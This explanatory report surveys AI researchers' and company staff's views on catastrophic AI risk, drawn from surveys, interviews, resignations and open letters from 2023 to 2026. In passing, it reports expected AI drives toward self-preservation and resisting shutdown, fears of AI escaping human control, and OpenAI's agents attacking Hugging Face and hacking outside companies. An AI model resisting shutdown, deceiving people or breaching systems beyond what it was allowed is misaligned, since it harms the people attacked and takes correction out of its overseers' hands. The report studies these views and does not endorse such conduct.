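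Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated, trust that it could be switched off and want AGI sooner. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives towards self-preservation and wanted more caution. These clusters are correlations between answers, which a smooth range of opinion from relaxed to worried would also produce, so they do not show that researchers fall into two camps. Average answers to several disputed statements were near the midpoint of the scale.

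The differences between professions are even less certain, because the published averages are consistent with groups of only seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry. The safety researchers clearly differ from the other participants, but fourteen people are too few to represent industry.

Field randomly assigned each reader one of four texts: Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicts rapid progress towards superhuman AI; or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and no text demonstrably shifted views more than another.

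Field interprets this as a sign of robust worldviews. A simpler explanation is that the test was too weak to detect anything but a large effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and each spent less than five minutes on it. Some comments suggest why readers resisted. One reader dismissed a forecast that extended a trend line, arguing that by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than the smallest length in physics.

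Experiments of this kind are rare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the attendees were members of the public, not practitioners.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Most of Field's respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For instrumental convergence, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. In the abstract, the 21% is wrongly described as the share who had heard of the term. For "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 23% knew the term well or fairly well.

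These figures measure knowledge of terms. Some 43% were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for what many practitioners do every day when they choose the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Half of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, so many of them must have accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

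Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Including safety researchers, who know the terms from their work, also inflates such results. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The average answer of the seven safety researchers means that none of them can have agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out raises the 15% to a little over 20%. The remaining gap is based on about twenty people.

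The Gates interviews are better evidence for Field's suggestion, because many interviewees were hearing the argument for the first time. Of the 55 who accepted the argument about goal specification, 30 had not heard of AI alignment, the field that studies the problem. Some researchers had evidently not shared the concern because they were unfamiliar with it. But those who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument, so explaining it to everyone would probably not convince a large minority.

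### Company and academic researchers on automated AI research

By 2025, companies were trying to automate AI research, which made the debate about it a practical matter for them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September of that year for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

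Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would amplify all the other risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six worried about losing their own relevance or jobs. Yet 16 doubted, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive, so at least 11 people considered the risk severe and urgent while doubting explosive growth.

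The result of 20 out of 25 cannot be generalised to the field because of how the team recruited participants. It invited 182 people, some of whom it found by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through recommendations and its own contacts, including a training programme for safety researchers. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever think about the problem.

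The contrast between workplaces is more informative. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. Participants gave several explanations:

- Company staff see the newest models and remember how often predicted limits have failed to appear.
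- Company leaders encourage discussion of these scenarios, while an academic who raises them risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
- People who already believe in rapid progress leave universities to join frontier companies.
- Frontier companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

If better information explains the gap, academics should move towards the companies' view as they see what the models can do, but the gap could persist if people choose workplaces that suit their beliefs. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, but participants named evidence that would change their minds. Some pointed to the length of software task that AI can complete, which was one to two hours at the time, and one suggested 40 hours as the level to watch for. The evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to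 27 hours on its newer tasks. Interviewing the same 25 people again would now be a useful test.

On regulation, participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise threshold, such as a test score, may not reflect the real danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. One company researcher thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Several sceptics preferred mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured such transparency measures, but the detailed results mention only five who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. The paper also gives two figures for how many participants expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One is 17 of 25, and the other, in the detailed results, is half of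 the 20 who gave a clear answer. A single researcher developed the interview categories and an AI model sorted many of the answers, so small differences in these counts mean little.

### Hinton and Bengio, LeCun and Ng

The best-documented changes of mind are those of two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, told an interviewer in spring 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain, but now saw AI as a fairly imminent existential threat. He left Google so that he could speak freely.

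His reasoning was about hardware. Digital computers calculate exactly, and copies of a model can share what they learn far faster than people can, since human speech carries only about 39 bits per second. He concluded that a system built on the same principles as human intelligence would quickly surpass it. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* adds that he feared a flood of fake text and images in the short term, and later AI that learns to manipulate people. He had changed his estimate of how capable the machines would be and how soon, which made the older arguments about control matter more to him.

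In 2019, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on the control problem. He followed the argument but did not change course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably be very different from existing systems, so safety work seemed premature, a view close to Ng's. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures when it came out. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning that he had thought would require new ideas. He shortened his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the open letter calling for a pause.

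Bengio had spent years working on deliberate reasoning, which he considered the main missing ability, and had an idea of how to supply it. A researcher who believed several other abilities were missing could reasonably change their forecast much less after watching the same demonstration.

His account also complicates Field's explanation. He knew Russell's argument for more than three years before it moved him, and he began reading more about AI safety after his concern had grown. That reading reinforced his concern by convincing him that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. A survey in late 2023 would have recorded him as both familiar with the subject and worried, but his worry had led to much of his reading.

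Bengio also describes emotional reasons: he thought about his young grandchild and found it painful to consider that his life's work might be destructive. People remember such changes imperfectly, and reporters simplify them. TIME describes a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but Bengio remembers looking for errors first. He also denies a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry. This suggests that he did not come to believe in the risks because the belief was comforting, though it doesn't show that he is right.

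Yann LeCun, who shared the award and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not change his mind after seeing the same systems. He has said that today's AI does not pose catastrophic risks, and has long argued that language models lack abilities essential to human-level intelligence. Ng did not change his mind either, and both men later opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds when they came to believe that human-level AI was close. Neither seeing ChatGPT nor knowing the arguments was enough to change an expert's mind. In the Gates interviews, researchers who thought that AGI would never arrive were likewise less likely to accept either argument. But four famous men are a poor basis for generalising. ESPAI's respondents also moved their forecasts for human-level AI much earlier after ChatGPT, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe did not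 rise.

Self-interest could explain views on either side, but it doesn't help decide which side is right about AI. Meta employed LeCun, and Bengio admits that researchers tend to avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image. But Hinton and Bengio gained a new public role from their warnings.

### Researchers who became less worried

Bengio himself is the clearest case of declining worry. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how anyone could solve the problem. He became more optimistic because of his work at LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". Such a system would predict and explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone or resist shutdown. It could also check the behaviour of AI agents.

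Bengio had not rejected the original arguments. Scientist AI is meant to avoid instrumental convergence by removing the goals on which it depends. This approach is unproven at the level of the best commercial models, and Bengio acknowledges that few others who worry about catastrophic risk share his confidence. He also leads the organisation whose method he is praising. He remained interested in regulation despite his optimism about a technical solution. Later in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he called for stronger official oversight.

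It is much harder to find accounts by practitioners who once feared catastrophe and then concluded that the arguments were wrong. Such people may be rare, but an engineer who quietly stops worrying would also attract less attention than a famous scientist who resigns to warn the world. ESPAI's figures are consistent with there being many such people, since high estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome became less common during the period when Hinton and Bengio became alarmed.

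## Open letters to the whole field

Open letters also record only the people who speak up. People who sign are willing to put their name to the text, but they may not believe every sentence in it. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, since the person may have disagreed, feared their employer's reaction, disliked the organisers or never seen the letter. Nobody knows how many people considered signing, so no letter has a response rate.

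Unlike most of the surveys, open letters have public signatures, so anyone can check which texts the same person accepted and which they did not. Before ChatGPT, people who disagreed about AI's dangers could still sign the same text. Leaders of AI laboratories and sceptics such as Yann LeCun all agreed to the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* One principle asked developers to cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but it did not commit them to any specific action. The letters that followed ChatGPT made stronger claims or demands, and fewer of the same people signed each one.

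### The pause letter of March 2023

The first open letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of models that would surpass GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the main developers. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check compliance.

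The letter asked whether people should automate all jobs, let machines flood the media with propaganda, develop minds that might replace humans, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. People who worried only about fake news and people who expected extinction could both agree with much of this.

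Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, when the letter became news. The institute's page later showed 31,810. A study from that spring put the total at over 50,000, perhaps because it counted signatures the institute had not verified. Anyone could sign the letter online, so none of these totals shows how many practitioners supported it.

Some of the first signatures were false. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that the names of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared at the top of the list before the press embargo ended, and that the rapper Ja Rule's name was also there. The institute confirmed that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that people also impersonated LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute removed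 the false names and stopped displaying new ones until it had checked them.

For a few days, then, the list included the head of the company the letter would have affected most and one of the field's best-known sceptics. The mistake damaged the letter's credibility, but it does less to weaken the letter as evidence of practitioners' views, because the institute told Vice it had contacted the notable signatories directly. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

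Some prominent signatories had reservations about the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI methods, said it was imperfect but had the right spirit. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea.

### Why experts signed it

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed. The two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. At least eight of the contributors worked on AI or machine learning, including Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. Others came from fields such as psychiatry, business and software.

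Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought a pause was the wrong measure. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, objected to both the request and the reasons for it. A third signatory had not read the whole letter.

Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority also did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario at the center of the letter, though they give no count. A few worried mainly about existential risk, but many more were preoccupied with misinformation, fraud, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, military uses and lost jobs. Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger".

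They all thought companies were developing AI too fast. Several described this as bad engineering. Barto said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge doesn't just build one and let the public try it. Others wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" and believed they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know.

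The two kinds of worry overlapped. Barto also described the problem of specifying goals. Benjamin Rosman, who studies robotics and machine learning, feared that developers might get only one chance to do some things right. Both ideas are part of the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, although the same people talked mostly about engineering standards, propaganda and fraud.

The signatories' accounts in this study cannot explain why other people refused to sign. Three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those who disagreed with the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The study was done for a course and was not peer reviewed. Even so, it shows that, contrary to a common reading of the letter, not everyone who signed feared extinction and expected a pause. Rosman described signing after weighing up the text and finding that "on average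 the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first paper the letter cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of the race to build ever larger language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

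*Stochastic Parrots* had warned about large models for other reasons. In posts that Vice quoted, Bender said the risks were about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the natural environment and the supply of reliable information, and had never been about AI being too powerful. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and her three co-authors attributed harm to the people and companies who deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

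The two sides disagreed less about policy than their rhetoric suggested. Both wanted watermarks, and the audits and liability rules proposed in the letter would also have made companies more accountable. They mainly disagreed about which dangers justified such rules, including whether talk of future AI distracted from harm that was already happening. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

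She also objected, on practical grounds, that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4 (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Without a measure of power, companies could not have known which training runs to stop. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, called the proposed solution vague and ineffective. She preferred rules requiring transparency about training data and laws on where and when companies may use language models.

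Other critics suspected commercial motives. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that the pause would mainly stop OpenAI and let its competitors catch up, and that many signatories worked for such competitors. Musk had just founded an AI company, xAI, but had not yet announced it. This is a good reason to doubt his motives, but it does not explain why retired academics signed.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

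Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It had more than 350 signatories at its launch on 30 May, including researchers, executives and other professionals (Goudarzi, 2023).

The new letter's signatories included people who had not signed the pause letter. Altman signed, as did Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Musk and Wozniak did not sign, and neither did anyone from Meta.

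The new statement was more alarming than the pause letter, since the only danger it named was extinction. But it proposed no measures, so OpenAI could sign it and continue training models. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was necessary. Meyer replied that the new statement, at 22 words, hardly contained more detail, but the call for a pause was gone. He suggested that it appealed to the companies because it emphasised how powerful their products were without limiting what they could do next.

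The organisers had another reason to keep it short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Fortune that a longer text can obscure its main message and that "people might object to small details". Suppose a letter makes five claims, each acceptable to 80% of researchers, and their opinions on the claims are independent. Only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, would accept all five, so a letter with a single claim could attract more than twice as many people. In reality the opinions are related, and Vardi signed a letter he mostly disagreed with. But researchers who take each sentence literally are likely to sign only short texts.

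Neither explanation fits Hinton well. He had been unwilling to criticise companies while he worked for Google, and he left the company between the two letters. His signature in May therefore does not show that he preferred the second text or that he had changed his mind since March. Differences between the two lists of signatories are not always evidence of a change in opinion.

The statement received some of the same criticism as the pause letter. Bender again wanted people to focus on what companies and the people in them were already doing. Kriti Sharma, an executive at Thomson Reuters, thought the signatories were right to recognise the risks but wanted them to discuss AI's benefits too. But the statement proposed no policy, so critics had to argue about whether the danger deserved such a high priority. A practitioner who considered extinction unlikely could still sign, because even a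 small chance of it might justify as much effort as preventing a pandemic.

### The openness statement of October 2023

LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had rejected both the pause and the warnings of extinction, supported the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Mozilla published it on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. More than 70 people signed at the launch. They called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" to be a global priority, a phrase also used in the extinction statement.

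The signatories accepted that people could abuse openly available models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They described the idea that only tight corporate control can prevent large-scale harm as "naive at best, dangerous at worst". This was a claim about who should control AI, so people with very different estimates of the danger could support it. The statement does show that prominent sceptics of existential risk were willing to argue on safety grounds. Companies later disagreed over the same question, and 235 of them signed a letter in favour of open weights in July 2026, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

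### The call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand than its first, calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

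When the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter, over 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right. The total later passed 134,000. Because the signatories had such varied occupations, the total is better evidence of public interest than of support within the field.

The newsletter presented the breadth of the list as proof that "opinions are changing on the matter". The list alone cannot prove this, because some of the most prominent signatories had held the same opinion since 2023:

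| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | – | Signed | Signed |
| Sam Altman | – | Signed | – |
| Yann LeCun | – | – | – |

Altman signed only the text that required nothing of his company. Hinton supported both a warning and a prohibition once he was free to speak. For these five people, an employer's interests and the strength of the demand explain who signed which text at least as well as any change of belief after May 2023.

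Few people at frontier AI companies publicly supported the prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, none in company leadership. It found nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Peng Zhang, the head of the Chinese developer z.AI, was the exception among executives.

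Only fifteen employees signed, but signing meant calling for a ban on their employers' declared goal. When a letter in July 2026 asked only for the ability to slow down later, over 1,200 people at such companies signed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits its wording, which let people support preparations without agreeing that it was time to act or endorsing a particular view of the risks. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because nine months had also passed and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies.

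The main objection to the 2025 statement, made by the policy analyst Dean Ball among others, was that it did not explain how a prohibition would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of agreement can motivate people to work out the details. That may be true of legislators and campaigners, but practitioners would probably need to know which experiments the ban would stop before they could judge it, and "superintelligence" is even harder to define than "more powerful than GPT-4".

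### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe, November 2026

The Center for AI Safety organised another statement, this time about a single company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

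About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

The statement's website listed 92 signatories with their job titles. Seven clearly build or study AI systems: Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, George Hotz, Guillaume Verdon, Judea Pearl, Thomas Dietterich and Paul Rosenbloom. About seven more might count as practitioners, including a statistician and the founder of a company that makes AI for children, so practitioners made up roughly 8% to 15% of the list. Roughly 25 signatories worked on AI safety or campaigned about it, and eleven were mathematicians. The rest were mostly lawyers, philosophers, writers, other scientists and activists. No signatory listed a current job at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic.

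The list therefore doesn't measure what practitioners think of Anthropic. It is more interesting because it includes people with opposing views. Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, appears alongside Max Tegmark, whose institute had called for a pause and then a prohibition. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

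Such a coalition is possible because the text attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic. Signatories can therefore accuse the company of hypocrisy without believing the warning. Even Dietterich, who had refused to take the 2023 ESPAI survey because of its slant, could sign this text without contradicting himself.

The charge that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" can also be read in different ways, so people who want more regulation and people who want less could both sign. An accelerationist can take it to mean that the company wants rules that would burden smaller competitors. The organisers had almost the opposite complaint. According to Constantin, they accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February.

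In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. The company's share prospectus warned of catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI, so the signatories described that part of its position correctly. Whether developing a technology one considers dangerous is reckless depends on what competitors would do otherwise, which the statement does not address.

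Nolan presents the dispute mainly as a break between Anthropic and safety specialists who had once been among its closest allies. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This is one person's account of the specialists he knows, and specialists' opinions can't be taken to represent those of the wider field.

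### Did the pause letter backfire?

Critics of the pause letter have argued that it did more harm than good by turning researchers against one another or against the whole subject of catastrophic risk. There is good evidence that some views hardened, but it comes from a fairly small group of people who had already taken public positions.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe the conflict between researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with powerful future AI. They trace it to several years before the letter and find that it became more prominent in the eighteen months after it. Researchers concerned with present harms accused the other group of hype, elitism and taking money and attention from real problems, and were accused in turn of using insults in place of arguments. Bristow and colleagues worry that the perceived conflict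 affects trust among people who work on AI.

Their sources are largely articles, letters and social media posts, which document what people said in public but do not measure how many researchers held these views before or after the letter. Media coverage could also have made an old quarrel more visible without making anyone more hostile. The letter clearly gave people an occasion to quarrel, since it cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors replied, but that does not mean it caused the quarrel.

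The split also did not prevent later cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI's present harms, and Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the philosophies behind much of the concern about extinction, both signed the 2026 statement on Anthropic. Tegmark and Nate Soares, who lead organisations devoted to that concern, signed it too. A shared opponent is a weaker reason to cooperate than a shared view of the problem, but their cooperation suggests that the hostility between the two sides was not permanent.

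If the letter had provoked a backlash among ordinary practitioners, ESPAI's October 2023 wave should have shown it. Fewer respondents than in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is consistent with a backlash. But estimates of extinction risk and support for safety research hardly changed, and the share who blamed concern about AI mostly on misunderstanding fell slightly, when a backlash should have raised it. ESPAI did not ask about the letter, so it could have missed a modest backlash.

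Another version of the argument is that the pause letter strengthened opposition to regulation by linking safety with pauses and closed models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, predicted in March 2023 that exaggerated fears would lead companies to lock their models down. Seven months later, LeCun, Ng and others signed the openness statement. This fits his prediction that openness would come under pressure, but the signatories were responding to governments that were by then considering controls on advanced models. The statement does not show how much the pause letter contributed. The evidence so far that the letter turned practitioners in general against safety or regulation is anecdotal.

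### Did the letters make the subject easier to discuss?

The opposite claim is that the letters made it respectable to talk about catastrophe. This was an explicit aim of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its introduction noted that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it sought to create "common knowledge", so that people who take these risks seriously would know about one another.

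An open letter could plausibly make researchers more willing to voice concern about AI without changing anybody's opinion of it. In a department of 100 researchers, 40 might be worried, but each will speak only if they believe at least 20 colleagues agree. If everyone guesses that the number is ten, all 40 stay silent, and their silence seems to confirm the guess. A public list of respected names can correct it. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, many respondents similarly underestimated their colleagues' support for regulation.

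Several signatories of the pause letter mainly wanted publicity, and they got it. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter was "the only way" to get so much attention from the media and regulators. Joe Kwon, who works on making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with the attention even if the pause failed. Within ten weeks of the letter, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Altman's complaint about the pause letter also suggests that it had forced companies to state a position.

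It is harder to show that practitioners themselves talked more freely. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn attention to the subject even without the letters, and Hinton and Bengio said they had changed their minds because of what they had learned about the technology. One participant in the interviews that Field and colleagues conducted in 2025 still thought that an academic who raised the prospect of runaway AI progress risked being treated as a crackpot. The letters may have reduced the risk of speaking more for senior researchers and executives than for people whose careers depended on their colleagues' approval.

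## Statements and resignations by staff of AI companies

Staff of frontier AI companies see new models first, so their warnings may be better informed. They also have more to lose, because they can forfeit their jobs and valuable shares if they criticise the company in public. But many of the best-known warnings have come from safety specialists. Journalists tend to call both these specialists and model builders "AI researchers", which makes it hard to tell whether anyone who builds models has changed their mind.

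### From "Right to Warn" to the resignations of early 2026

When the safety specialist Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). On 4 June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Thirteen people signed it, six of them anonymously, and most of the named signatories had worked on safety. The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could result in human extinction.

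The signatories argued that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and cannot be relied on to share it voluntarily, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. They asked companies to:

- stop making employees promise not to criticise them over risks
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns internally
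- let staff raise concerns about risks with regulators and the public
- not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

An engineer who thought extinction far-fetched could support all four demands, so the letter is weak evidence of how likely its supporters thought a catastrophe was. It is better evidence of working conditions. If companies did discourage criticism, the silence of most model builders before 2024 does not show that they were unconcerned.

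Later that year some employees also supported California's SB 1047 in a public letter, but the best-known departures were still those of safety specialists. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and later said that he too had been worried about the danger (Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*). These resignations show that some specialists had lost confidence in their employers, but not what the people training the models thought.

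### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Far more model builders spoke up on 28 July 2026, when employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too quickly for people to understand or control. They added that society might need more time to deal with the risks, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

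The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, is wrong. They also proposed no limit on computing power, no threshold for action and no new regulator, and did not mention extinction.

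Dean Ball, who had criticized the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, signed the new statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the first day's list of signatories and 70 personal comments in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The comments show how much the signatories disagreed. Two signatories worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Nicholas Joseph, who leads this work at Anthropic, thought it prudent to be able to slow down because a rapid acceleration might be dangerous. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown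 soon.

Signatories' views of the risk varied widely, so a signature shows little about how high a person's p(doom) is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, feared that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. Mowshowitz reports that Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%.

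Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this vagueness was misleading. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares said he suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. The vague wording helped to attract signatures, but it also makes it harder to tell what people meant by signing.

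### Who signed, and what a signature meant

On the first day, 1,134 people signed. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison, and roughly 1,400 by September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Several signatories were in charge of building models, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed with his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and now ran Safe Superintelligence. Senior safety specialists also signed, including Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan of Google. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg were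 not among the senior people named at the top of the list.

As a share of staff, the numbers were small. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
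| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
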